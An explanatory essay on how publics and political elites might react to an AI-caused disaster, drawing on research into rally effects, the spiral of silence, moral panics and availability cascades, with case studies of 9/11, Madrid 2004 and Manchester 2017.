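# How publics and elites would react to an AI-caused disaster: rallies, silenced dissent and misplaced blame

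## What research on rallies, silence and panic says about disasters

A salient AI-caused disaster is a sudden, widely noticed event that does serious harm and that the public attributes, rightly or wrongly, to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. None had happened by December 2026, so researchers can only infer whom people would support after one, who would speak out or keep quiet, and whom people would blame. Political scientists and sociologists have studied these reactions for decades, mostly in wars, terrorist attacks, accidents and scares about crime or pollution. Applying their work to AI means reasoning by analogy, and some of their theories lead to different predictions.

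### What counts as an AI disaster

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew up a severity scale for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if someone dies. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a whole society, possibly beyond its own capacity to cope.

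That scale measures harm, but public reaction depends at least as much on attention and belief. A single death on video can fill the news for weeks, while a faulty benefits algorithm may slowly hurt thousands of people and get little attention. People can also blame AI for a disaster that had another cause. Some events, called warning shots, fall short of the worst outcome but matter mainly because they make a larger future danger believable. Perset and Aranda would class many of these as AI hazards, which include near misses.

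An AI disaster can begin as an accident, as misuse by a person or as an attack by a state. The OECD definitions cover both malfunction and deliberate misuse, without a separate category for state attacks. That suits a reporting system, but the public would react very differently depending on the cause. Suppose the power fails across several American states. If a utility's own AI control software malfunctioned, people would suspect the utility, the developer and the regulator that let them go ahead. If an extortionist used an AI model to write the malicious code, people would want the criminal caught, but they could also hold the company that sold the tool responsible. If a foreign military did it, they would see that country as an enemy.

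In the first days, nobody may know which of these happened, and governments have no settled procedure for such a case. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident but leaves the response to each country. In April 2026 there were still no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

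### Rally effects

A rally effect is a sudden, usually temporary rise in support for a leader or government after a dramatic event. The political scientist John Mueller first studied it systematically in his article *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). He used answers to a question Gallup had asked some 300 times between 1945 and January 1969, whether Americans approved of the way the president was doing his job. Mueller used regression to separate the influence of major international events from that of time in office, economic slump and war.

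Mueller (1973), as quoted in *Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003), set three conditions for a rally: the event must be international, it must directly involve the United States and particularly the president, and it must be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". He found that the public reacted in much the same way to good and bad international events. John F. Kennedy's approval peaked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, though Mueller attributed this partly to how early in Kennedy's term it came.

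An accident at an American AI company would fail Mueller's first condition because it would be domestic. It would probably fail the second too, since the president would have neither ordered it nor been its target, although a president who visibly took charge of the response might become involved afterward. It would meet the third only if the harm happened all at once rather than building up slowly. Mueller's conditions therefore give no reason to expect a rally after a domestic AI accident, and a president who had championed the industry might well share the blame. An AI-enabled attack by a foreign state would meet all three conditions. Misuse by a private person falls in between, depending mostly on whether the culprit looks foreign. If that is right, a leader facing an ambiguous event has a political reason to describe it as an attack.

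Mueller's list of events that set off rallies also included "dramatic technological developments", such as the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. A rival country's AI breakthrough might likewise set off a rally without any disaster. The political scientist Richard Brody later checked the list against four more presidencies. Summits with the Soviet Union and turning points in ongoing wars were as likely to be followed by a fall in approval as by a rise, but more than three-quarters of 45 events of the other types (sudden military interventions, major diplomatic actions and technological developments) set off rallies. Neither list had anything like the attacks of 11 September 2001, which set off the largest rally on record.

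Researchers disagree about why people rally. One account is that patriotism leads people to support the president in a crisis because he stands for the nation. Brody argues instead that rallies depend on elites, meaning the officials, legislators, executives, leading experts and editors whose position lets them shape policy or coverage. When opposition leaders hold back from criticism, journalists have nothing critical to report, and the public concludes that the president must be doing well. Hetherington and Nelson think that patriotism better explains how rallies begin and that elite silence helps explain how long they last. On their reading, politicians fall silent because the public has already rallied. They point to John Connally, a Republican presidential candidate who criticised Jimmy Carter the day after Iranians seized American hostages in 1979. The public reacted with such hostility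 that Connally reversed course and called on everyone to rally behind the president.

### The spiral of silence

Connally had at least spoken first. Many people with an unpopular opinion never voice it. In 1974 the German pollster Noelle-Neumann offered roughly the following explanation in *The Spiral of Silence*.

1. People fear isolation, and for most of them avoiding it matters more than their own judgement.
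2. They therefore watch their surroundings, including the mass media, to work out which opinions are gaining ground and which are losing it.
3. Those who think their side is winning speak up with confidence. Those who think it is losing grow unsure of themselves and say less.
4. Everyone now hears the confident side more often, and the other side less often, than the real numbers warrant, so the next round of estimates leans further the same way.
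5. More of the losing side go quiet or change their minds, until only one opinion remains that a person can voice in public without fear of sanctions.

A view can therefore seem rare even when many people hold it. Noelle-Neumann proposed that when people expect the balance of opinion to change, their willingness to speak depends more on the balance they expect than on the current one. A sceptic who is outnumbered in the week after a disaster, but is sure that the mood will pass, would then have less reason to keep quiet. On two topics in the surveys, the losing minority was at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann took these minorities to be a "hard core" of people who had become unwilling to conform after a long struggle and were perhaps used to isolation. People who have argued about the dangers of AI for years, on either side, might form such a core. Silence would then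 be more common among people who came to the subject late and hold their views loosely.

### Moral panic and the folk devil

Neither theory predicts whom people will blame. The usual starting point for that question is the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1972 study of the British reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In a moral panic, concern and hostility towards a supposed threat grow out of proportion to the harm. A folk devil is the person, group or thing cast as the villain in such a panic.

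Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, breaks Cohen's account of moral panics into stages. First, a condition, episode or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The authorities find ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Then the problem fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen was wary of fixed sequences and accepted that this one could stop at any point. Some panics leave only a memory, but the one over the Mods and Rockers affected the law, as Parliament toughened a drugs bill that was already on its way.

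In 1994, the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda replaced the stages with five criteria. *Concern* about a group's behaviour rises, which polls, news coverage and lobbying can show. *Hostility* grows towards the group as an enemy of respectable society. Some *consensus* forms, across society or a good part of it, that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault. *Disproportion* means that the concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify, and *volatility* means that the panic erupts and subsides quickly.

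Disproportion is central to the idea of moral panic and draws most of the criticism. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, observes that disputes over disproportion tend to go nowhere because people are measuring both actual conduct and the size of a potential threat. Goode replied to critics that the concept has substance and that researchers can measure it. That may hold for street crime, where the police keep figures, but measurement would be much harder after an AI disaster. A sweeping law could look excessive compared with the deaths so far, yet too weak compared with the larger disaster that the event had made believable.

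Another difficulty is that, as Garland notes, "moral panic" is almost always an outsider's label, and sociologists seldom apply it to alarm that they share. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on such panics, set out to debunk fears about child pornography on the internet, but after looking into it he tried to raise the alarm himself. People who use the term therefore reveal something about how serious they think the danger is. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) already apply it to AI in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, and add that the industry itself feeds the fear.

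Consensus may also be harder to reach than it was in Cohen's day. Garland argues that more media outlets, counter-experts and activists now defend folk devils, so many would-be panics become disputes between rival camps. This conflicts with the spiral of silence, in which one opinion comes to dominate. A large AI company would be an unusually well-defended folk devil because it has lawyers, lobbyists and friends in government. A small foreign laboratory or the volunteers who maintain a free model would have less protection, so some of the blame might shift to them. If they did not cause the harm, this would be wrong-target blame, which is blame or policy directed at someone or something that did not cause the harm.

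### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how such errors spread. In an availability cascade, a belief about a risk spreads because vivid repetition makes it seem likely and doubting it becomes socially risky. The process starts with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Two social forces then amplify this habit: people who know little about the risk adopt what others appear to believe, and people who have doubts hide them to protect their reputations. Each new statement of alarm makes the next one easier to believe and harder to contradict. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They may work in government, business, the media or campaign groups, and their motives may be selfish or unselfish.

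Alar, a chemical that American growers used on apples, is one of their examples. In 1989 an environmental group estimated from early animal tests that about one exposed preschool child in 4,200 would develop cancer by the age of six. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of an apple bearing a skull and crossbones. Shops and schools removed apples, and one caller asked whether it was safe to pour apple juice down the drain. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but the first correction came after demand had collapsed, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market anyway. Officials who urged restraint risked seeming careless about children. Growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million. Two scientists, however, defended the original alarm in the *Washington Post* as sound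 science.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "cascade" when some people's alarm frightens others, not when millions of people watch a disaster and each independently takes fright. Alarm can spread quickly, as it did after TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Rumours of terrorism spread, and although officials apparently did not believe them, a denial would have seemed callous. A White House commission proposed extensive new safeguards against terrorism within 45 days of its creation, and most of them soon became law, at a direct cost to taxpayers of about $400 million a year. In 2000 federal investigators concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded.

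The crash produced a policy aimed at the wrong target, and Kuran and Sunstein suspect that it was also an overreaction, meaning that its costs exceeded the harm it could reasonably be expected to prevent. They argue that by making flying slower and more expensive, the new rules may have pushed some travellers into cars, which are more dangerous. Part of the problem is that people are less sensitive to probability when a danger frightens them. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes experiments in which people would pay no more to remove a vividly described cancer risk when it was ten times larger, and wanted about the same compensation for a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock as for a certain one. A small chance of a much worse AI disaster is the kind of risk that people misjudge in this way, and they could react too strongly or too weakly.

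### Focusing events and policy windows

Fear alone does not produce new laws. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that puts a problem at the top of the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, added that the public and policymakers learn of such an event at the same time, so officials have no head start in deciding what it means. In the 1980s, John Kingdon, another political scientist, had described how problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. In his account, action depends on a policy window, the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

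Love Canal, a neighbourhood built on a chemical dump in New York State, fits both ideas. The EPA had been drafting an ambitious law on hazardous waste before the national press took up the story in 1978. Coverage of sick children and black sludge then created public demand for action, and 80 per cent of Americans favoured a prompt federal response. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies never showed that the site had posed a significant risk to anyone. They concede that such campaigns can also do good by forcing attention to problems neglected for years.

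After an AI disaster, a bill that had already been drafted would have an advantage over one that still had to be written, whether or not it addressed what went wrong.

### Careful dissent

Careful dissent is reasoned public disagreement with the prevailing response. Dissenters can argue that the response is too harsh, too weak or aimed at the wrong target, and each position meets different kinds of pressure. For example, if criminals used a freely downloadable AI model to shut down hospitals, the government might ban the release of such models. One critic might say the ban is too harsh because it hurts security researchers more than criminals. Another might say it is too weak because it doesn't cover the more powerful models that companies keep to themselves. A third might say that the hospitals had ignored known software flaws and that the money should go to fixing them.

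Critics who call the response too harsh are the most likely to be suspected of not caring about the victims, as Alar's defenders were. When Democratic leaders in Congress called the invasion of Grenada "gunboat diplomacy" in 1983, public anger drove them into silence or support. Critics who want a tougher response avoid that suspicion, but they still have to tell a rallying public that its leader has fallen short. The argument about the hospitals depends on facts that investigators may need months to establish, and by then it may be too late. Researchers counting the people who fell silent after a disaster therefore also have to record what those people would have said.

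### How far the old cases can reach

These findings come from a small and unrepresentative set of events. Brody's 45 events cover only one country and eight presidents. Hetherington and Nelson attribute the rally effect to the American practice of making one person both head of government and symbol of the nation, so countries that divide those roles may behave differently. Noelle-Neumann asked West Germans in the early 1970s whether they would join an imaginary conversation on a train about subjects such as abortion law and capital punishment, and did not test whether they would speak up in a disaster.

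Scholars also tend to study the episodes that drew a strong reaction. Kuran and Sunstein say they picked their examples because the data "nicely illustrate" the argument, and they admit in a footnote to exploiting the reader's own availability heuristic. Famous cases can show that something happens and how it works, but not how often, because the crashes and leaks that people ignored left little to study. Attacks after which no leader gained support and accidents that changed no law are just as useful for estimating frequency, but they are harder to find.

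None of the cases involves a large AI disaster, so the predicted reaction depends largely on the analogy chosen. An analogy to a terrorist attack assumes that people would see an enemy behind the event, while one to a nuclear accident assumes they would see a machine and the company and officials who vouched for it.

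## The September 11 attacks and the largest recorded rally

On 11 September 2001, members of the terrorist network al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and crashed them into the World Trade Center in New York, the Pentagon and a field in Pennsylvania, killing nearly 3,000 people. In a Gallup poll that had ended the day before, 51 per cent of Americans approved of how President George W. Bush was doing his job. By 15 September 86 per cent did, and a week later 90 per cent, the highest rating Gallup had recorded for any president. Pollsters also kept asking about Congress, trust in government and the state of the country, so researchers can use this rally to test rival explanations of why people rally.

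### The size and length of the rally

*Bush Job Approval Reflects Record "Rally" Effect* (Moore, 2001) lists 16 occasions since 1941 when a president's approval rose by 10 points or more in Gallup polls. Seven followed an attack, a threat or American military action. The last column of the table below divides the rise by the share of Americans who had not approved beforehand.

| Event | Before | After | Rise (points) | Duration | Rise as share of non-approvers |
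|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 72% | 84% | 12 | 30 weeks | 43% |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | 61% | 74% | 13 | 31 weeks | 33% |
| Mayaguez incident, 1975 | 40% | 51% | 11 | 25 weeks | 18% |
| Hostages seized in Iran, 1979 | 38% | 51% | 13 | 16 weeks | 21% |
| Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | 60% | 74% | 14 | 8 weeks | 35% |
| Gulf War begins, 1991 | 64% | 82% | 18 | 41 weeks | 50% |
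| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 51% | 86% | 35 | over 18 months | 71% |

Bush's rise was almost twice the previous record, set by his father. The gap is smaller over a longer period, because the elder Bush's approval climbed in steps from 58 per cent in early January 1991 to 89 per cent at the end of the Gulf War, a gain of 31 points.

The 2001 rally also faded slowly. Bush's rating took almost six months to fall to 80 per cent. It was still 66 per cent a year after the attacks (Moore 2002, *Rally Effect of 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Virtually Gone*) and 58 per cent just before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The invasion added 13 points, but Gallup found that this gain had disappeared by July.

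Approval of Congress rose even more than Bush's had in the first few days, and fell sooner. It doubled from 42 to 84 per cent by mid-October, the highest since Gallup began asking in 1974, then fell to 62 per cent by January. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to handle domestic problems, which had little to do with terrorism, rose from 60 to 77 per cent, then fell to 63 per cent within a year.

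The share of people satisfied with the way things were going in the country also rose, from 43 to 61 per cent, within days of the attacks. Moore suggests that support for the war in Afghanistan may explain this, but most of the rise came three weeks before the war began. People may have been expressing solidarity rather than judging how the country was doing.

An ABC News poll in January 2002 supports the same conclusion. In it, 69 per cent trusted the government most or all of the time when the interviewer first mentioned national security and the war on terrorism, but only 38 per cent did when the interviewer mentioned the economy, health care and education instead. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that trust surged because people were judging the government by its handling of the crisis, and fell once they returned to their usual criteria. The rally did not draw more people to Bush's party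 in the first month, as the share of Americans who called themselves Republicans stayed at 32 per cent.

### Why it was nearly three times the rally of 1941

Pearl Harbor was also a surprise attack that killed thousands of people on American soil, yet Franklin Roosevelt's approval rating rose only 12 points afterward. In *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon*, the political scientist Matthew Baum attributes the small gain to Roosevelt's existing popularity, which left few people to win over.

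Baum assumes that people close to the line between approving and disapproving of a president are the most likely to change their minds. Most of a president's own party already approve, so those who might switch are mainly independents and mild opponents. A president should therefore gain most when a weak economy or a hostile Congress has pushed these people into disapproval. Attention to politics also matters, because people who follow it closely can argue against what they hear, and people who ignore it may hear nothing.

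Baum tested this using Gallup polls and every major American use of force between 1953 and 1998. After a Republican president used force, approval among Democrats rose by five points on average. When the president was a Democrat, approval among Republicans hardly changed. Baum attributes this partly to Republicans being better educated and more settled in their views. Rallies were largest among people with a high-school education and smallest among those who had been to college.

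The 2001 figures fit well with Baum's view that a large rally requires room for approval to rise. In CBS polls taken before and just after the attacks, Bush gained 7 points among Republicans and 42 among Democrats. But room to rise explains only part of the difference between his rally and Roosevelt's in 1941. Roosevelt's gain equalled 43 per cent of the people who had not approved of him. At that rate Bush would have gained 21 points, but he gained 35. Jimmy Carter had more room than either when Iranians seized the American embassy in 1979, but he gained only 13. Baum does not claim that room is enough to cause a large rally.

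### Patriotism and the silence of the opposition

If Mueller is right that people support the president in a crisis out of patriotism, most presidents should gain support in most such crises, whatever their opponents say. If Brody is right that the public takes its cue from opposition leaders, presidents should get no rally when those leaders criticize them early on, and an existing rally should shrink once the criticism starts.

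The first days of the 2001 rally do not show whether patriotism or opinion leaders drove it. Bush's approval had already reached 86 per cent in an ABC News/*Washington Post* poll on 13 September, but by then Democratic leaders were also supporting him. Brody himself came to expect that later studies would find that both patriotism and opinion leaders had played a part.

The seizures of two American ships are a better test of whether patriotism explains rallies. North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo* in 1968, and Lyndon Johnson got no rally. Cambodian forces seized the merchant ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, and Gerald Ford's approval rose 11 points. Brody argued that patriotism could not account for the difference. Hetherington and Nelson reply that Ford sent in the Marines while Johnson left the *Pueblo* in North Korean hands, so only Ford gave patriots an action to support. That is plausible, but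 it changes the theory so that a rally requires the president to act as well as a crisis.

Brody's account fits the events of 2002 better. Democrats criticised Bush over energy, corporate scandals and the economy, but most of their leaders still supported his conduct of the war on terrorism. His approval among Democratic voters fell from 84 per cent to 45 per cent by October, still well above the 28 per cent of August 2001. The criticism could have caused this fall, which might have been larger if Democratic leaders had also criticised the war. But memories of the attacks were also fading, and his approval might have fallen in much the same way if the Democrats had said nothing.

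### Anger and anxiety

Many psychologists assumed that people rally because they are afraid and want a strong leader to protect them. Alan Lambert, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), and his colleagues tested this in experiments that began in 2003. According to WashU's *Anger drives support for wartime presidents* (2010), they first recorded how 136 students felt about Bush, war and patriotic symbols. A randomly chosen half then watched eight minutes of a CNN documentary on the September 11 attacks, while the others solved anagrams. Those who saw the film became much angrier, and most became more favourable to Bush and his military policies, whatever their initial politics. Their views on abortion and school prayer did not change.

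Three further experiments tested whether the result depended on the film or on something particular to Bush. In one, students wrote about their own memories of the attacks. In another, they recalled something that still made them angry, such as a broken romance or a fight with a sports coach, and even this made them more supportive of military action. The last experiment replaced Bush with an invented hawkish politician and produced the same effect. When the researchers separated the two emotions statistically, anger raised support for the president and anxiety somewhat lowered it. Lambert argues that anxiety lowers support because war is risky and anxious people avoid risk.

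College students watching a film two years later are weak evidence of how a country under attack would react, but other studies found similar results. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, found in a national telephone survey that Americans who perceived a greater threat wanted retaliation more, whereas anxiety made people more averse to risk. Eadeh and Lambert (2025), in *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven "Shifts to the Right"*, ran three experiments with 2,395 people. In one, participants read a news story about a terrorist attack or an article about food intolerance, then rated a politician who favoured a military or a diplomatic response. Across the experiments, anger rather than fear accounted for the shift towards conservative positions, which occurred only on issues connected with terrorism.

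Anger therefore explains the wish to hit back, but the polls of 2001 recorded a much wider change. People also had more trust in the government's handling of domestic problems, which we would not expect from the experiments. Nor can anger explain the seven rallies on Moore's list that followed hopes of peace, such as the 16 points Richard Nixon gained from the Vietnam peace agreement in 1973.

### National honour and blame

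Most American crises have produced no large rally, which the sociologist Yuval Feinstein takes as evidence against a patriotic reflex. *United or Divided* (Feinstein and Ben-David, 2026) summarises the conditions that he thinks set the exceptions apart. The country must take substantial military action against a widely hated enemy that people see as the aggressor. People must also feel that the enemy has humiliated the nation, and the leader must promise to restore its honour and win back the respect of other countries. These conditions explain the *Mayaguez* and *Pueblo* cases without adjustment. They fit 2001 only if the expectation of military action is enough, because Bush's approval peaked two weeks before the bombing of Afghanistan began.

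Israel in October 2023 met all these conditions. Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, killed more than 1,100 people in a surprise attack and took 251 hostages. Feinstein and Ben-David surveyed the same panel of Jewish Israelis in the spring of 2023 and again in October and December. After the attack, nearly all supported air strikes on Gaza, and trust in the army stayed high. But only about a third were even somewhat satisfied with the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, not significantly more than in the spring. During a smaller war in Gaza in 2014, his approval had doubled to about two-thirds.

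Israelis who were angrier at Hamas were more likely to support the air strikes but, if anything, less satisfied with Netanyahu. Opinions of him depended instead on whom people blamed for the attack. Earlier that year, his government had tried to curb the Supreme Court, setting off the largest protests in the country's history. Israelis who had opposed the plan in the spring tended to blame the government, while supporters tended to blame the protesters for making the country look weak.

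The survey covers only Israel, which the paper calls an extreme case, and leaves out its Arab citizens. Still, it distinguishes uniting against an enemy from uniting behind a leader, which are easy to confuse in the American data. In 2001 Americans did both, perhaps because few blamed a president who had been in office for less than eight months. Trust in the government rose even though its intelligence agencies had failed to stop the attacks. The leaders of Spain and Britain saw no such benefit after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and Manchester in 2017.

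### What Congress passed

Congress passed the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* on 14 September, three days after the attacks, by 420 votes to 1 in the House of Representatives and 98 to 0 in the Senate. It allowed the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against any nation, organisation or person that he determined had planned, committed or aided the attacks, or had harboured those responsible. It did not name an enemy or set an end date.

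Some members of Congress had proposed a formal declaration of war, but the White House sent its own draft, and many members were surprised at how much power it gave the president, according to New York Historical. Congress would probably have authorised force against al-Qaeda even if Bush's approval had stayed at 51 per cent. The rally is more likely to have affected the wording, because a member who wanted narrower terms would have had to argue for them that week against a president whom almost nine in ten Americans supported.

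The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law within seven weeks of the attacks. The Senate passed it 98 to 1, with Russ Feingold of Wisconsin casting the only vote against it. The House was less united by then, and 66 members voted no.

### Barbara Lee's vote

Barbara Lee, a Democrat who represented Oakland, California, cast the only vote against authorising force. Lee was not a pacifist. In an interview nine days later, which Common Dreams (2013) quotes, she objected to granting "that broad power to any president" and said that Congress had to take part in the decision. She also thought that force alone would not work, and told the Los Angeles Times for *Congress' One Vote for Restraint* that military action was "a one-dimensional reaction to a multidimensional problem". She believed, too, that people should not make critical decisions while they are grieving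 and angry.

Before the vote, Lee consulted constitutional lawyers, her pastor and her predecessor in Congress, Ron Dellums. She also talked to colleagues, and later told WBUR for *The longest war* (2021) that it worried her that so few were sure how they would vote. She made up her mind on the day of the vote at a memorial service in Washington, where a clergyman prayed that Americans would not "become the evil that we deplore" as they acted. Fellow Democrats urged her to change her vote.

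If many members were unsure on the day of the vote, the 420 to 1 result overstates how convinced the House was. Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence would predict this, although some of the undecided may have concluded that the resolution was right. Lee resembles the "hard core" who speak up anyway. She had cast the only vote against a 1999 House resolution on the bombing of Yugoslavia, which passed 424 to 1, and had worked for 11 years for Dellums, a veteran critic of military spending. She also represented one of the most liberal districts in the country, so she risked far less than a doubter from a closely divided district would have.

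Even so, Lee's vote drew a fierce reaction. She received 20,000 emails in three days, and plainclothes police guarded her office, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Storm Greets Lone Dissenter in Vote to Broaden Bush's Powers* (2001). Some senders praised her conscience and others called her clueless. She got so many death threats that the Capitol Police insisted on round-the-clock protection, and many people predicted she would lose her seat, according to The Nation's *Barbara Lee Has to Vote*.

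Barbara Lee kept her House seat for another 23 years after voting against the 2001 authorisation of force. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 for her bill to repeal the later authorisation for the Iraq war. When the Taliban retook Kabul that August, the Los Angeles Times published *Road to vindication* (2021) about her. She gave up her seat to run for the Senate in 2024 and lost the primary, but her colleagues applauded when she cast her last vote in the House. Her reputation recovered, but far too late to affect the war she had voted against.

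### If the attacker is not a foreign enemy

Most of these explanations, like Mueller's conditions, imply that a rally would be unlikely after an accident at an American AI company. With no aggressor to punish and no lost national honour to win back, opposition politicians would have little reason to withhold criticism. Baum's account is less clear-cut, because an unpopular president's approval rating would have plenty of room to rise unless most of the people who disapproved were firm opponents.

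Lambert drew a similar conclusion in 2010, while oil from BP's Deepwater Horizon well was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. He thought even a quick end to the spill would probably not give Barack Obama a lasting rise in approval, because no military enemy was involved. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, many Americans were angry at the Bush administration for its slow response. In an experiment reported in *Seeing Red*, researchers made some people angry and others sad before asking about the government's performance in that disaster. Anger had united people in 2001, but here it divided them by strengthening the link between being a Republican and taking the Republican side.

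Anger would not necessarily push opinion to the right. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Eadeh in which reminders of dangers in health care or the environment made people angry and moved them towards liberal policies on those issues, because they saw liberals as better at handling them. By analogy, an AI disaster would help whichever party the public already trusted more on AI. If the public trusted neither, the anger might help no one, or it might help a politician who had warned of the danger.

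A leader can gain support even without a human enemy. Lehrer's *Rallying around the leader in times of crises* found in German surveys from the Covid-19 pandemic that a sense of threat raised approval of the head of government, while anxiety lowered it. A virus that keeps spreading gives people a reason to want their government to succeed. An AI system that was still causing damage and could not be shut down might have the same effect, but an accident that was over by the time people heard of it would mainly leave them asking whom to blame.

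The Israeli survey is probably a better guide to whom people would blame than the American polls of 2001. People's views of the government's most divisive policy six months before the attack predicted whom they would hold responsible. Americans who already thought the government had let AI companies do as they liked would probably blame the government and the companies. Supporters of the industry might blame a careless customer, a hacker or China. A president could then try to direct the anger at one of these targets and promise to punish it. The target would not have to be responsible for the disaster, since Lambert's students became more willing to support military action after thinking about old romances and sports coaches.

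## Madrid 2004 and Manchester 2017: attacks after which leaders gained nothing

In March 2004, three days before a general election, Spain suffered the deadliest terrorist attack in its history. The government blamed the wrong group, and voters removed it from office. In May 2017, a suicide bomber struck Manchester during a British election campaign, and the prime minister, Theresa May, gained no support. Both were sudden attacks with a foreign connection, so Mueller would have expected a rally after each.

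### Four days in Spain

On the morning of Thursday 11 March, ten bombs exploded on four Madrid commuter trains, killing more than 190 people. Almost everyone suspected ETA, a Basque separatist group that had killed more than 800 people since the 1960s. This was a reasonable guess, since police had stopped a van carrying ETA explosives towards Madrid less than two weeks earlier. Prime Minister José María Aznar telephoned newspaper editors to assure them that ETA was responsible, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the group by name at Spain's urging. But that same day, police found a van near a station on the line containing detonators and a tape of Koranic verses. The interior minister disclosed the find that evening and said ETA was still the main suspect.

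Early on Friday police defused an unexploded bomb. It contained a mobile phone and a type of explosive that ETA did not normally use. ETA denied involvement in the attack. About 11 million people marched against terrorism that evening, and some shouted "Who did it?" The government still treated ETA as its main suspect.

On Saturday police used the phone to find and arrest three Moroccans and two Indians. Spanish law forbids campaigning on the day before an election, but text messages brought thousands of protesters to the offices of the governing People's Party. They accused the party of hiding the truth. Its candidate, Mariano Rajoy, called the protests illegal on television. A leading Socialist replied that Spaniards deserved a government that did not lie to them. After midnight the government announced that it had a video claiming responsibility for the attack on behalf of al-Qaeda.

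The Socialists won on Sunday with 43 per cent of the vote to the People's Party's 38 per cent. A Spanish court later convicted members of an Islamist cell and found no evidence that ETA had taken part.

The government had an obvious motive for blaming ETA. The government's hard line on Basque separatism was popular, whereas an Islamist attack would remind voters that Aznar had supported the American invasion of Iraq, which most Spaniards opposed. Ministers may have believed on Thursday that ETA was responsible, but by Saturday many voters thought they were sticking to that claim until the polls closed.

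From Noelle-Neumann's theory, we would expect doubters to keep quiet in a week of national mourning. The text messages may have helped prevent this by showing doubters that others shared their suspicion.

### Did the bombings decide the election?

Most polls before the attack had put the People's Party ahead, but polls can be wrong, and studies that questioned voters afterwards reached contradictory conclusions. *Voting after the Bombings* (Montalvo 2011) instead compares people who voted before the attack with people who voted after it. Spaniards living abroad had already posted their ballots by 11 March, and officials count those ballots separately. Montalvo measured how each group's vote had changed since the previous election. He assumed that the two groups would have shifted equally without the attack, so that any extra shift among voters in Spain was due to it. On this estimate, the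 attack had a large effect and caused the government to lose the election.

That assumption may not hold, because an emigrant in Buenos Aires sees little of a Spanish campaign and may care about different things. People abroad also voted earlier, so the method would count an ordinary late swing to the Socialists as an effect of the bombs. Even if the estimate is right, it covers everything that happened between Thursday morning and Sunday, including the deaths, the government's account of them, the protests and the reminder of Iraq. It cannot show how the People's Party would have done if ministers had said on Thursday evening that they did not know who was responsible.

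The People's Party received only about 560,000 fewer votes than in 2000, while the Socialists gained some 3.1 million and turnout rose by seven points. These totals suggest that most of the government's supporters stayed with it, and that it lost mainly because people who had not voted Socialist before, including many who had stayed at home in 2000, now did.

Some Spaniards also rallied, though to the state rather than the party in power. In *The Curious Case of Theresa May*, Holman, Merolla and Zechmeister (2022) call Spain a mixed case because research found that trust in the national government and other political institutions was higher after the bombings.

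### Theresa May and the Manchester bombing

On 22 May 2017 an Islamist extremist blew himself up at a concert in the Manchester Arena and killed 22 other people, many of them young. The general election was 17 days away. Theresa May, the prime minister, led the Conservatives, whom voters tended to trust more on defence. She had also been home secretary for six years, in charge of policing and counter-terrorism. Holman and colleagues therefore chose her as a leader who should have had a rally if the usual theory was right.

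The British Election Study, an academic survey, interviewed more than 33,000 people throughout the campaign, about half of them before the bombing and half after. Since nobody could have timed an interview around the attack, the two groups should differ only by chance and by what happened in between. Holman and colleagues found that May's average rating on a scale from 0 to 10 was about a third of a point lower after the bombing, and that people were 5 percentage points less likely to choose her over the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, as the best prime minister. Corbyn's rating rose by 0.4 points.

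The researchers attribute this to May's gender. They argue that voters associate political leadership with men and, in a security crisis, want qualities they think of as masculine, so they judge a female prime minister by a higher standard. People with the most negative views of women, measured in earlier rounds of the survey, lowered their opinion of her more than three times as much as people with the most positive views. The researchers also ruled out a general British reluctance to rally, because Tony Blair's ratings had risen after the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52 people.

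The main weakness is that May was already losing support before the bombing. Horiuchi and Johnson (2026), in *Reassessing Gendered Reactions to Terrorist Attacks*, plotted the same answers by day and found a steady decline throughout the campaign. Once they adjusted for this trend, the bombing had no significant effect in either direction. They also tested false attack dates, from ten days before the real one to ten days after, and every false date appeared to produce a slump when they did not adjust for the trend. A separate Gallup survey under way in Britain at the time also showed no change in approval.

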